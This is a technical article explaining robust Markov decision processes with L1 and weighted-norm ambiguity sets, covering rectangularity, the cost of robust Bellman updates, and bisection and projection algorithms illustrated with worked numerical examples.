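# Fast solvers for robust Markov decision processes with L1 and weighted-norm ambiguity sets

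## Robust MDPs and the cost of one Bellman update

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential decisions under uncertainty, in which each choice brings an immediate payoff and affects the situation in which the next choice arises. Operations researchers developed the model in the late 1940s and 1950s, often with inventory management in mind, and it later became the basic framework of reinforcement learning. In a robust MDP, the decision maker does not know the model's probabilities exactly and seeks the policy that performs best under the least favourable probabilities in a plausible set. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, trace the idea back to the 1970s and list applications in medical decision-making, hospital operations, production planning and energy systems.

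This protection requires more computation. Solvers for either kind of model usually update their estimate of every state's value many times, and in a robust MDP each update contains its own optimisation problem.

### The ordinary model

An MDP has S states and A actions. In each period, the decision maker observes the current state s and picks an action a. The process then moves to state s′ with probability pₛₐ(s′), and the decision maker receives a reward rₛₐ(s′). In an inventory problem, the state could be the stock on hand, the action could be the order size, and the randomness could come from customer demand. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

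A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, while a randomised policy fixes a probability πₛₐ for each action a in each state s. Either kind is stationary if the rule depends only on the current state rather than on the entire history. A reward t periods away has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value function v gives the expected total discounted reward from each state onward.

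The best attainable value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\; p_{sa}^{\top}\left(r_{sa}+\gamma v\right)$$

The product pᵀz is an expected value, the sum of p(s′)z(s′) over all next states. For each next state, the vector z = r + γv adds the reward for the transition to the discounted value of that state. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for v, computing the right-hand side for every state, replacing the guess with the results, and repeating until the values converge. Each update of all states takes O(AS²) operations, because each of the SA state-action pairs needs a sum over S next states.

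Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses an example small enough to solve by hand. From a start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state with probability 1 − p. Action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If p = 0.7, the best policy always takes action 1, and the start state has value 0.7γ/(1 − γ²).

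### The worst case over a set of models

Suppose now that p is unknown, or known only through a limited record of past transitions. The obvious remedy is to estimate the probabilities and solve the MDP as if the estimate were correct. But a policy's value depends on the transition probabilities through the inverse of an S × S matrix, and a policy that is optimal for the estimate can do badly under probabilities close to it. The robust approach collects all the transition probabilities that the decision maker considers plausible in an ambiguity set 𝒫 and solves

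$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi,p}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\right]$$

where rₜ is the reward in period t. It is customary to imagine the minimisation as the work of an adversary, nature, who knows the policy and answers with the worst probabilities in the set. The pessimism has a statistical justification. If a set built from data contains the true probabilities with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the optimal robust policy earns in reality no less than its computed worst case.

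With no restriction on the shape of 𝒫, this problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly), even when the policy is fixed and only nature chooses. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and co-authors that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a directed graph contains a round trip through every vertex exactly once. Each of the graph's n vertices becomes a state with a single action, and the reward is 1 whenever the process is at the starting vertex. Nature may pick any transition matrix that follows the edges of the graph and whose rows and columns all sum to 1. It minimizes the reward by keeping the process away from the start for as long as possible, but the condition on the columns caps the average return time at n steps. The total reward is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this bound only if the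 process returns after exactly n steps every time, which requires a Hamiltonian cycle. A fast method for computing nature's best answer would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

With a general ambiguity set, the best policy may also need randomization and memory. In the example with the good and bad states, suppose nature can choose only p = 0 or p = 1. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin and earns γ/(2(1 − γ²)), about 2.4 for γ = 0.9. A decision maker with memory can toss the coin once, infer p from the resulting state, and reach the good state on every later visit, for a total of about 4.3.

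### Rectangular ambiguity sets

Under the column condition in the Hamiltonian cycle proof, nature's choice in one state restricts its choices in the others. Rectangularity rules out such links. An ambiguity set is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product over states, so nature picks the transitions out of each state s from that state's own set 𝒫ₛ. It is sa-rectangular if it is a product over state-action pairs, with a separate set 𝒫ₛₐ for each pair. In *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020) credit the sa-rectangular theory to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), and the s-rectangular theory to Le Tallec (2007) and to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

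The product structure restores dynamic programming because the Bellman equation for a state involves only the transitions out of that state. If nature's choices do not interact across states, the minimisation over the ambiguity set splits into S small minimisations, one in each state's Bellman equation. As Grand-Clément points out, the set of stationary policies is also a product over states, which is partly why ordinary MDPs are easy to solve. Rectangularity gives nature's set of choices the same product structure.

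The two kinds of set differ in what nature sees before it chooses the transition probabilities. With an sa-rectangular set, nature chooses them separately for each action, which is equivalent to choosing after it sees the action. With an s-rectangular set, one joint constraint covers all the actions in a state. Nature then sees the state and the policy, including its action probabilities, but must choose before it sees which action is drawn.

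The three-state example shows the difference. Let p be any number between 0 and 1, the same for both actions, so that the set is s-rectangular. Nature can reduce the decision maker's earnings to zero by setting p = 0 against a policy that always takes action 1, or p = 1 against one that always takes action 2. Choosing between the actions by a fair coin toss reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, so the only optimal stationary policy is randomised. If each action instead has its own p, the set is sa-rectangular. Nature then sends both actions to the bad state, and every policy, including the randomised one, earns zero.

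In general, under sa-rectangularity, the worst-case value of a mixture of actions is the weighted average of the actions' separate worst cases. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Under s-rectangularity, the worst-case transition probabilities depend on the mixture, and a mixture can have a higher worst-case value than any single action. The optimal mixing probabilities can even be irrational. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and γ = 1/2, the optimal policy takes one of the actions with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73.

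Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, states that stationary randomised policies suffice for s-rectangular sets if each 𝒫ₛ is convex. The example of the decision maker with a memory shows why convexity matters. The set containing only p = 0 and p = 1 is s-rectangular but not convex, and memory helps the decision maker. If nature can also choose p = 1/2, the decision maker can learn nothing from the first transition, and the advantage disappears. Norm balls are convex, so the condition holds for every set considered from here on.

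According to a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and co-authors, reported by Ho and colleagues in 2026, sa- and s-rectangularity are essentially the only structures that admit a general dynamic programming decomposition, and so allow Bellman updates, without further restrictions on the rewards. Researchers have found tractable cases outside these two classes, such as sets in which a few underlying factors drive all the transition probabilities, but these rely on special structure.

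Solving a robust MDP exactly can be hard even when its ambiguity set is rectangular. Pérez studies ambiguity sets described by linear inequalities and asks whether some policy guarantees a value above a given threshold. This problem is in NP for sa-rectangular sets. For s-rectangular sets, it is only known to be in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. A polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem would also give one for parity games, a long-studied class of two-player games on graphs. These results concern exact solutions when the discount factor is part of the input. When the discount factor is fixed, robust policy iteration solves the sa-rectangular case in polynomial time.

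### Weighted L1 balls

A popular way to build a rectangular set is to start from a nominal distribution p̄ₛₐ, usually an estimate from data, and admit every distribution within a certain distance of it. The weighted L1 norm measures the distance as the sum over next states of a positive weight times the absolute change in probability:

$$\lVert p-\bar p\rVert_{1,w}=\sum_{s'}w(s')\,\lvert p(s')-\bar p(s')\rvert$$

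The largest distance that nature may use is the budget κ. In the sa-rectangular version every pair of state and action has its own budget, and in the s-rectangular version all the actions of a state draw on a single one. Writing Δ for the set of all probability distributions over the S states, the two sets are

$$\mathcal{P}_{sa}=\left\{p\in\Delta:\ \lVert p-\bar p_{sa}\rVert_{1,w_{sa}}\le\kappa_{sa}\right\}$$

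$$\mathcal{P}_{s}=\Big\{(p_{1},\dots,p_{A})\in\Delta^{A}:\ \sum_{a}\lVert p_{a}-\bar p_{sa}\rVert_{1,w_{sa}}\le\kappa_{s}\Big\}$$

In a small example, three next states have values z = (10, 4, 0) and nominal probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the expected value is 6.2. With all weights equal to 1, moving a probability of 0.2 uses 0.4 of the budget, since one entry falls by 0.2 and another rises by 0.2. A budget of 0.4 therefore lets nature move 0.2 from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value to 4.2. Raising the weight of the worst state to 3 doubles the budget needed to move probability there from the best state. Nature then does better to move 0.2 from the best state to the middle one, for an expected value of 5.0. The weights thus affect where nature moves probability as well as how much it can lower the expected value.

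An sa-rectangular set is in general a special case of an s-rectangular one, because a product over state-action pairs is also a product over states. But Ho and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that sa-rectangular L1 balls are not a special case of s-rectangular L1 balls. If two actions have a budget of 0.4 each, nature may use both budgets in full, so a shared-budget ball that contains this set needs κₛ = 0.8. That ball also allows nature to use all 0.8 on one action, which the separate budgets forbid. No single shared budget reproduces the separate ones, so an algorithm for the s-rectangular ball does not automatically handle the sa-rectangular ball.

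The s-rectangular model is less conservative than the sa-rectangular one only when its shared budget is suitably smaller than the sum of the separate budgets. If the shared budget equals that sum, the s-rectangular ball contains the sa-rectangular set, so its worst case is at least as bad. The example therefore qualifies the common claim, made by Ho and colleagues, that sa-rectangularity gives nature too much power and often leads to overly conservative policies.

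### The robust updates

The robust Bellman update puts nature's minimisation inside the ordinary one. For an sa-rectangular set it reads

$$(\mathfrak{L}v)(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\;p^{\top}\left(r_{sa}+\gamma v\right)$$

For an s-rectangular set the decision maker chooses a probability d(a) for each action, and nature answers with one distribution per action, all under the joint constraint:

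$$(\mathfrak{L}v)(s)=\max_{d}\;\min_{(p_{1},\dots,p_{A})\in\mathcal{P}_{s}}\;\sum_{a}d(a)\,p_{a}^{\top}\left(r_{sa}+\gamma v\right)$$

Evaluating a given policy π calls for the robust policy update, in which the maximum disappears and only nature optimises. The sa-rectangular form is a weighted average of A separate minimisations, while the s-rectangular form remains one joint minimisation:

$$(\mathfrak{L}_{\pi}v)(s)=\sum_{a}\pi_{sa}\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}p^{\top}\left(r_{sa}+\gamma v\right)$$

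$$(\mathfrak{L}_{\pi}v)(s)=\min_{(p_{1},\dots,p_{A})\in\mathcal{P}_{s}}\;\sum_{a}\pi_{sa}\,p_{a}^{\top}\left(r_{sa}+\gamma v\right)$$

All four updates are contractions, the property that makes ordinary value iteration work. If two value functions differ by at most c in every state, they differ by at most γc after one update. This bound follows from two properties of transition probabilities. They sum to 1, so adding c to every entry of v raises every updated value by exactly γc. They are also nonnegative, so increasing v never lowers an updated value. Each update therefore has exactly one fixed point, which is the optimal robust value function for 𝔏 and the worst-case value function of π for 𝔏π.

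Robust value iteration therefore proceeds as in an ordinary MDP. It starts from any value function and repeatedly applies 𝔏 to all states, and each update multiplies the error by at most γ. The user can decide when to stop from the size of the last change. If no state's value moved by more than ε, the value function before that update was within ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum, and the policy that attains the maxima in that update is within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the best robust policy.

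The guarantee weakens as the discount factor γ approaches 1. About 22 updates are enough to cut the error to a tenth when γ = 0.9, but it can take about 230 when γ = 0.99. Six digits of accuracy can then take well over a thousand updates, so the time each one takes matters.

### What one update costs

In an ordinary update, each pair of state and action calls for one weighted sum. In the sa-rectangular update, the same pair calls for the solution of an optimisation problem. With an L1 ball this problem is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear. An auxiliary vector ℓ stands in for the absolute changes in probability:

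$$\min_{p,\,\ell}\; z^{\top}p\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\ell\le p-\bar p\le\ell,\quad p\ge 0,\quad \mathbf{1}^{\top}p=1,\quad w^{\top}\ell\le\kappa$$

The program has 2S variables, and general-purpose algorithms solve it in O(S^4.5) operations in the worst case. Updating all states once requires solving SA such programs. They must all be solved again for the next update because v and therefore z have changed, even though p̄, w and κ have not.

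Ho and colleagues write the s-rectangular update as one linear program per state, even though the update multiplies the decision maker's unknown d(a) by nature's unknown pₐ. For fixed d, nature's problem is linear, so linear programming duality turns it into an equivalent maximisation, which merges with the decision maker's maximisation over d. The resulting program has on the order of SA variables and takes O(S^4.5 A^4.5) time to solve in the worst case. There are fewer programs than in the sa-rectangular case, S instead of SA, but each is far larger because it covers all the actions.

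The last column of the table puts these bounds into numbers for a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, ignoring constant factors.

| Model | Work in one update of all states | Worst-case cost of each piece | Total for S = 1,000, A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | SA weighted sums | O(S) | 10⁷ |
| sa-rectangular L1 ball | SA linear programs | O(S^4.5) | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| s-rectangular L1 ball | S linear programs | O(S^4.5 A^4.5) | 10²¹ |

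The two large totals are worst-case bounds, and good solvers usually stay far below them. In their 2026 paper, Ho and colleagues put the practical complexity of the s-rectangular update at O(A³S³) with interior-point methods, a standard family of solvers. Value iteration repeats this update hundreds or thousands of times, and for the same problem size each one comes to 10¹², which is 100,000 times the figure for the ordinary update.

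A general-purpose solver makes little use of the simple structure of nature's problem. The sa-rectangular program has only one constraint, the budget, besides the requirement that p be a probability distribution. An ordinary update already takes S operations per state-action pair to read the nominal distribution. A method that solved nature's problem in O(S log S) operations would reduce the full robust update to O(AS² log S), a logarithmic factor above the ordinary update.

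## One budget shared by all actions: bisection for s-rectangular sets

When each action has its own budget, a robust Bellman update can treat the actions separately. The response function qₐ(ξ) is the lowest expected value that nature can force on action a with a budget of ξ. The sa-rectangular update evaluates this function at each action's budget and takes the largest result. In an s-rectangular ball, the actions share one budget, so any amount nature uses on one action is unavailable for the others. How nature divides the budget depends on how often the decision maker takes each action.

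An example with two actions and four next states illustrates the method. Both actions have z = (4, 3, 2, 1), all weights equal 1, and κ = 0.8. The nominal distributions are p̄₁ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1) and p̄₂ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), so the nominal expected values are 2.6 and 2.0. With equal weights, nature moves probability to the worst next state from the best one that still has any. A budget of ξ moves a probability of ξ/2. Each unit of budget lowers the expected value by (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 until the best next state has no probability left, then by 1, and finally by 0.5.

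| | Slope −1.5 | Slope −1 | Slope −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1: budget | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Action 1: value q₁ | 2.6 to 2.0 | 2.0 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.0 |
| Action 2: budget | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Action 2: value q₂ | 2.0 to 1.7 | 1.7 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.0 |

If the decision maker always takes action 1, nature spends the entire 0.8 on it and lowers its value to 1.6. Always taking action 2 guarantees only 1.2, so the best single action guarantees 1.6. But when nature spends everything on action 1, action 2 keeps its full value of 2.0, and a policy benefits from this only if it sometimes takes action 2. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin toss guarantees 1.75, because nature must commit its budget before the toss and what it spends on either action matters only half the time. The best mixture takes action 1 with probability 0.6 and guarantees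 1.76.

The linear program from the first section can find this mixture, but slowly. In *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) replaced the linear program with a search for a single number. They knew of no earlier fast method for s-rectangular updates.

### Reducing the update to one unknown

Nature's task has two parts. It divides the budget among the actions, giving ξₐ to action a, and then makes the best use of each share. The response functions already contain the answer to the second part, so only the division remains:

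$$(\mathfrak{L}v)(s)=\max_{d}\;\min_{\xi\ge 0}\Big\{\sum_{a}d(a)\,q_a(\xi_a)\;:\;\sum_a \xi_a\le\kappa\Big\}$$

The decision maker's probabilities d and nature's division ξ still depend on each other. Separating them takes three steps, and the first is to show that each qₐ is convex. Let p be nature's best distribution for a budget ξ, and p′ its best distribution for ξ′. The average of p and p′ is also a probability distribution. By the triangle inequality, its distance from the nominal distribution is at most the average of ξ and ξ′, so nature can choose it with the average budget. Its expected value is the average of qₐ(ξ) and qₐ(ξ′), so qₐ at the average budget is at most this value, and qₐ is therefore convex. Nature thus has diminishing returns, and the slopes in the table only become flatter as the budget grows.

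The maximum and the minimum can then be exchanged. The objective is linear in d for a fixed division ξ of the budget, and convex in ξ for a fixed d. The possible values of d and of ξ each form a closed, bounded and convex set, so a classical minimax theorem applies, and the decision maker can achieve the same value with or without seeing how nature has divided the budget.

This would be false if nature could not divide the budget freely. Suppose it had to spend the whole 0.8 on one of the two actions. The best mixture would then guarantee about 1.82, but a decision maker who saw nature's choice first would take the untouched action and earn at least 2.0. Because the two orders of play would have different values, the reformulation would give the wrong answer.

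After the exchange, the decision maker faces fixed numbers qₐ(ξₐ) and can do no better than take the action with the largest one. Nature's problem becomes

$$\min_{\xi\ge 0}\Big\{\max_{a}\,q_a(\xi_a)\;:\;\sum_a\xi_a\le\kappa\Big\}$$

Nature now has to lower the highest of the A values as far as possible. To bring it down to some level u, nature must bring every action down to u or below. For a given u, the cheapest way to do so is to find the smallest sufficient budget for each action separately. This is the inverse response function:

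$$q_a^{-1}(u)=\min_{p\in\Delta}\Big\{\lVert p-\bar p_a\rVert_{1,w_a}\;:\;p^{\top}z_a\le u\Big\}$$

It is zero if the action's nominal value is already at or below u. It is infinite if u lies below the smallest entry of zₐ, because no distribution can have an expected value under its worst outcome. Between these two levels it is the ordinary inverse of qₐ. The level u is within nature's reach exactly when the required budgets fit into κ, so the whole update becomes

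$$(\mathfrak{L}v)(s)=\min\Big\{u\;:\;\sum_{a}q_a^{-1}(u)\le\kappa\Big\}$$

An optimisation over A action probabilities and A distributions has become a search for one number. Here are the required budgets in the example, at every level where one of the inverse functions changes slope:

| Level u | Budget for action 1 | Budget for action 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
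| 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

With a budget of 0.8, nature can reach a level somewhere between 2.0 and 1.7.

The same reformulation applies to any norm because, as Ho and colleagues note in the 2018 paper, the response functions are always convex. The L1 norm matters for the algorithm because it makes the inverse functions piecewise linear and therefore easy to evaluate exactly.

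### Bisection on the value

The total budget that nature needs to reach a level u falls as u rises. We can therefore tell which side of a trial level u the answer lies on by summing the inverse functions at u and comparing the sum with κ. If the sum is at most κ, nature can reach u, so the answer is u or lower. Otherwise, the answer is higher.

Bisection needs a starting interval. The largest nominal value, 2.6 in the example, can serve as the upper end, since nature reaches it without using any of the budget. For the lower end, Ho and colleagues (2026) use the highest floor across actions, where an action's floor is the smallest entry of zₐ. The decision maker can always secure this much by taking the action with the highest floor. Both floors equal 1 in the example, so the search starts on the interval from 1 to 2.6.

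The first midpoint, 1.8, requires budgets of 0.6 and 0.133. Their sum, 0.733, fits within the shared budget, so 1.8 becomes the new upper end. The next midpoint, 1.4, requires 1.5, which is too much, so 1.4 becomes the lower end. The levels 1.6, 1.7 and 1.75 also exceed the shared budget, requiring 1.1, 0.9 and 0.817. The sixth midpoint, 1.775, requires 0.775 and fits. The answer now lies between 1.75 and 1.775, and 15 more tests would narrow the interval to less than a millionth.

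This version is easy to program, but the user has to choose a tolerance, and errors accumulate over the updates of value iteration. If each update is off by up to ε, the iteration may settle as far as ε/(1 − γ) from the optimal values, which is 100ε for γ = 0.99. A tight tolerance takes few extra tests because each one halves the error, but no tolerance is needed when the functions are piecewise linear.

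### An exact search over the breakpoints

For a single action, Ho and colleagues use a homotopy method, which follows nature's best distribution as the budget grows from zero. A small increase in the budget moves probability between only two next states, and the method picks the pair for which this lowers the expected value most per unit of budget. When the best pair changes, qₐ can change slope, and the method records the budget and the value of qₐ at this breakpoint. Swapping the two coordinates gives the breakpoints of the inverse function. The exact algorithm merges the breakpoint values of all actions into one sorted list and removes duplicates. It then runs a binary search on this list, so each trial level is a breakpoint instead of an arbitrary midpoint.

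The merged list in the example is 1.0, 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6. Testing 1.7 gives a total of 0.9, which exceeds the budget. Testing 2.0 gives 0.4, which fits. These two levels are neighbours in the list, so no inverse function changes slope between them and the total is a straight line. It falls from 0.9 to 0.4 as u rises from 1.7 to 2.0, and it passes 0.8 after a fifth of the way:

$$u=1.7+\tfrac{0.9-0.8}{0.9-0.4}\,(2.0-1.7)=1.76$$

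Two tests and one linear equation give the exact value. At this level, nature allocates 0.64 to action 1 and 0.16 to action 2. The resulting distributions are (0, 0.18, 0.4, 0.42) and (0.02, 0.2, 0.3, 0.48), and each has an expected value of 1.76.

Each action's inverse function is infinite below that action's floor, so the last step cannot interpolate from a breakpoint below the highest floor. The simplest remedy is to drop all such breakpoints and test the highest floor first. If the budget is large enough to reach that floor, it is the answer.

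### What the shared budget adds to the cost

With general weights, the homotopy method may have to consider up to S² pairs of next states, so its bound allows each response function that many linear pieces. In their 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues show that the homotopy method and the breakpoint search together take O(S²A log SA) time per state, up to lower-order terms. If the weights take only C distinct values, each function has at most CS pieces and the bound improves to O(CSA log CSA), which, like the general bound, does not depend on a tolerance.

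Nearly all of this time goes into finding and sorting the breakpoints. The binary search needs about log CSA tests. Each test looks up A inverse values, and each lookup is a binary search that takes log CS steps. The search adds a term of order A log CS · log CSA, which is log(CS)/(CS) of the main term, or about 1 percent when CS = 1,000. The joint constraint, which made the linear program so large, adds very little computation once the response functions are available.

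The number of distinct weights matters far more. For the problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions from the first section, the bound for updating all states with uniform weights is roughly 1.3 × 10⁸ operations, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10⁷ for an ordinary MDP. If all the weights differ, the bound rises to about 2.3 × 10¹¹, roughly a quarter of the practical estimate of 10¹² for interior-point methods. Ho and colleagues describe the s-rectangular method as quasi-linear in the number of states and actions, meaning linear up to a logarithmic factor, but that is accurate only when C stays small.

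The bound for distinct weights is a worst case. The homotopy method never moves probability to a next state if another one has both a lower value and a lower weight, and this often leaves far fewer pieces than S². The 2026 paper by Ho and colleagues removes a factor of S from the bound. Their method computes qₐ⁻¹(u) directly as a projection, without first constructing the response function, and updates all states in O(AS² log S) time. The outer search is again an ordinary bisection, which adds a logarithmic term for the tolerance that this figure omits.

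### Recovering the randomised policy

Value iteration needs only u, but the decision maker eventually needs a policy, and policy iteration needs one in every round. The bisection search does not produce one. When nature divides its budget into 0.64 and 0.16, both actions are worth 1.76, so every mixture of them earns the same against this division. But most of these mixtures are bad policies. If the decision maker always chose action 1, for example, nature would shift its whole budget to that action and reduce the value to 1.6.

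A good mixture must leave nature with no reason to shift its budget. Let fₐ be the slope of qₐ at nature's chosen budget. Spending a little more on action a lowers the policy's value at a rate of d(a) · |fₐ|. If this rate is higher for one action than for another, nature gains by moving budget towards it. The decision maker therefore makes the rates equal by choosing probabilities proportional to −1/fₐ:

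$$d(a)=\frac{-1/f_a}{\sum_{a'}\left(-1/f_{a'}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the actions whose value equals u after nature has used its budget. All other actions have nominal values below u, so nature uses none of its budget on them and the decision maker assigns them probability zero.

In the example, action 1 has slope −1 at a budget of 0.64, and action 2 has slope −1.5 at 0.16. The reciprocals of the slopes' magnitudes are 1 and 2/3, which normalize to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The decision maker takes action 2 less often because a small increase in budget lowers its value more.

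A short calculation confirms that nature cannot push this policy below 1.76. A convex function never falls below its tangent lines, so for any budgets ξ₁ and ξ₂

$$q_1(\xi_1)\ge 1.76-(\xi_1-0.64),\qquad q_2(\xi_2)\ge 1.76-1.5\,(\xi_2-0.16)$$

Multiplying the inequalities by 0.6 and 0.4 and adding them gives

$$0.6\,q_1(\xi_1)+0.4\,q_2(\xi_2)\ge 1.76-0.6\,(\xi_1+\xi_2-0.8)$$

The two budgets sum to at most 0.8, so the right-hand side is at least 1.76. The same argument proves the rule in general, provided that nature uses its whole budget at the optimum. It does so whenever all the slopes are negative, because with any budget left over it could push every action at level u a little lower.

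The factor 0.6 in the last inequality is the rate at which the guaranteed value in this state falls as the user increases κ to be more cautious.

Nature has other equally good responses to the policy (0.6, 0.4). If it uses the whole budget of 0.8 on action 1, the actions are worth 1.6 and 2.0, and the policy's value is still 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.76. But this division is not an equilibrium, because a decision maker who anticipated it would switch to action 2 and earn 2.0. Only the division into 0.64 and 0.16 makes both actions worth 1.76, so that the decision maker cannot gain by switching.

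The table repeats the calculation for other budgets to show when randomising guarantees a higher value than any single action. The third column gives the guaranteed value at the upper end of each budget range, and the last column gives the highest value that a single action guarantees with the same budget.

| Budget κ | Optimal probabilities | Guaranteed value | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|
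| 0 to 0.4 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 to 1.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 to 1.8 | (2/3, 1/3) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1.8 to 3.0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a small budget, nature cannot bring action 1 down to the nominal value of action 2, so the decision maker takes action 1. With a very large budget, nature can force the worst outcome whatever the decision maker does. Randomising helps only between these extremes. The action probabilities depend only on the slopes, so they stay constant over ranges of κ and then jump. At a jump, the value is at a breakpoint, where one of the functions has a different slope on each side. Either slope, or any value between them, gives an optimal policy.

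The formula with −1/fₐ breaks down if a slope is zero. A response function becomes flat once nature has moved all the probability to the action's worst next state. If such an action is at level u, the decision maker can take it with probability 1. Suppose the example had a third action that leads with certainty to its own worst next state, with a value of 1.9. Nature could lower the other two actions to 1.9 using 0.567 of the budget, but the remaining 0.233 could not lower the third, so the decision maker can guarantee 1.9 by taking that action alone.

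The condition that the flat action is at level u is essential, but the rule in the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues omits it. Under that rule, the decision maker randomises among all actions with zero slope whenever there are any. If the third action is worth 1.7 instead of 1.9, its response function is still flat, so the rule selects it. But the optimal value is still 1.76, and the mixture of the first two actions attains it. The 2020 paper by Ho and colleagues restricts the exception to actions at level u, which gives the correct policy, (0.6, 0.4, 0). Once the breakpoints and u are known, computing nature's budgets and the policy takes only O(A log S) time.

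### Evaluating a fixed randomised policy

Policy iteration also needs the robust policy update for a policy π that it already has. In terms of the response functions, this update is

$$(\mathfrak{L}_\pi v)(s)=\min_{\xi\ge 0}\Big\{\sum_a \pi_{sa}\,q_a(\xi_a)\;:\;\sum_a\xi_a\le\kappa\Big\}$$

The bisection on u does not solve the problem for a fixed policy, where the decision maker's probabilities are given instead of unknown. The method relies on the decision maker being able to switch to whichever action is worth most, which forces nature to lower the values of all the actions to a common level. Against a fixed policy, nature can ignore an action that the decision maker rarely takes.

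In the example, the policy (0.2, 0.8) has nominal value 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.12. Budget placed on action 1 initially lowers this value at a rate of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. On action 2 the rates are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 along the three pieces of q₂, all higher than 0.3. Nature therefore puts the full budget of 0.8 on action 2, which lowers that action's value to 1.2 and leaves action 1 at 2.6. The policy's worst-case value is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.48. Bisection on u would return 1.76, the worst-case value of the best policy, and so overstate this policy's.

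Ho and colleagues solve the problem in the 2020 paper by putting a price on the budget. A Lagrange multiplier λ charges nature λ for each unit it spends and replaces the joint constraint:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\sum_a \min_{\xi_a\ge 0}\big[\pi_{sa}\,q_a(\xi_a)+\lambda\,\xi_a\big]-\lambda\kappa\Big\}$$

The two problems have the same value because the original is a feasible linear program with a finite optimum, so strong duality holds. With λ fixed, nature can choose how much to spend on each action independently. It increases the spending on an action until the breakpoint where πₛₐ · |fₐ|, the rate at which an extra unit lowers the policy's value, drops below λ. A binary search over the action's breakpoints finds this point.

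An outer bisection adjusts the multiplier on the budget constraint, raising it if nature uses more than κ in total and lowering it if nature uses less. The search can start between zero and the steepest initial slope of any response function. The outer problem is also piecewise linear, and its slope changes only at the products πₛₐ · |fₐ|, so searching these values in sorted order again gives an exact answer.

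For the policy (0.2, 0.8), a multiplier of 0.6 is too high because nature allocates only 0.6 to action 2 and nothing to action 1. A multiplier of 0.35 is too low because nature allocates 1.2 to action 2, which is too much. At the correct multiplier, 0.4, nature is indifferent between all budgets from 0.6 to 1.2 for action 2, and the constraint sets the budget to 0.8. The objective is then 0.52 + 1.28 − 0.32 = 1.48, as before.

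## Projection methods and other norms

Each test in the bisection evaluates every action's inverse response function, the smallest budget that nature needs, at a trial level (u in the previous section, β from here on). In their 2026 paper, Ho and colleagues skip the list of breakpoints that the homotopy method builds first. They look directly for the distribution closest to p̄ among those whose expected value is at most β, and they allow other distances d besides the weighted L1 norm:

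$$q^{-1}(\beta)=\min_{p\in\Delta}\left\{d(p,\bar p)\;:\;z^{\top}p\le\beta\right\}$$

Finding the nearest point of a set in this way is a projection. The distance d has to be convex in p and zero only at p = p̄. Only the projection step of the bisection depends on d, so changing the ambiguity set only requires a different projection routine. The scheme works for every s-rectangular set in which one budget limits the sum of the actions' distances. It does not cover ellipsoids that link the actions' probabilities, or sets in which a few underlying factors determine them all.

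### The L1 projection as a search for a price

For the weighted L1 norm, the projection is a linear program with S unknown probabilities. Linear programming duality reduces it to a problem with a single unknown, α, which acts as a price. Suppose nature receives a credit of α, measured in units of budget, for every unit by which it lowers the expected value. Moving one unit of probability from next state i, the donor, to next state j, the receiver, uses w(i) + w(j) of the budget and lowers the expected value by z(i) − z(j). The net gain is

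$$\big(\alpha z(i)-w(i)\big)-\big(\alpha z(j)+w(j)\big)$$

The second bracket depends only on the receiver. Whatever the donor, the best receiver is therefore the next state with the smallest αz(j) + w(j). A next state gives up all its probability if the gain is positive and none if it is negative. Adding up the gains gives the one-variable problem, in which [x]₊ stands for x if x is positive and for zero otherwise:

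$$q^{-1}(\beta)=\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\;(\bar p^{\top}z-\beta)\,\alpha-\sum_i \bar p(i)\Big[\alpha z(i)-w(i)-\min_j\big(\alpha z(j)+w(j)\big)\Big]_+$$

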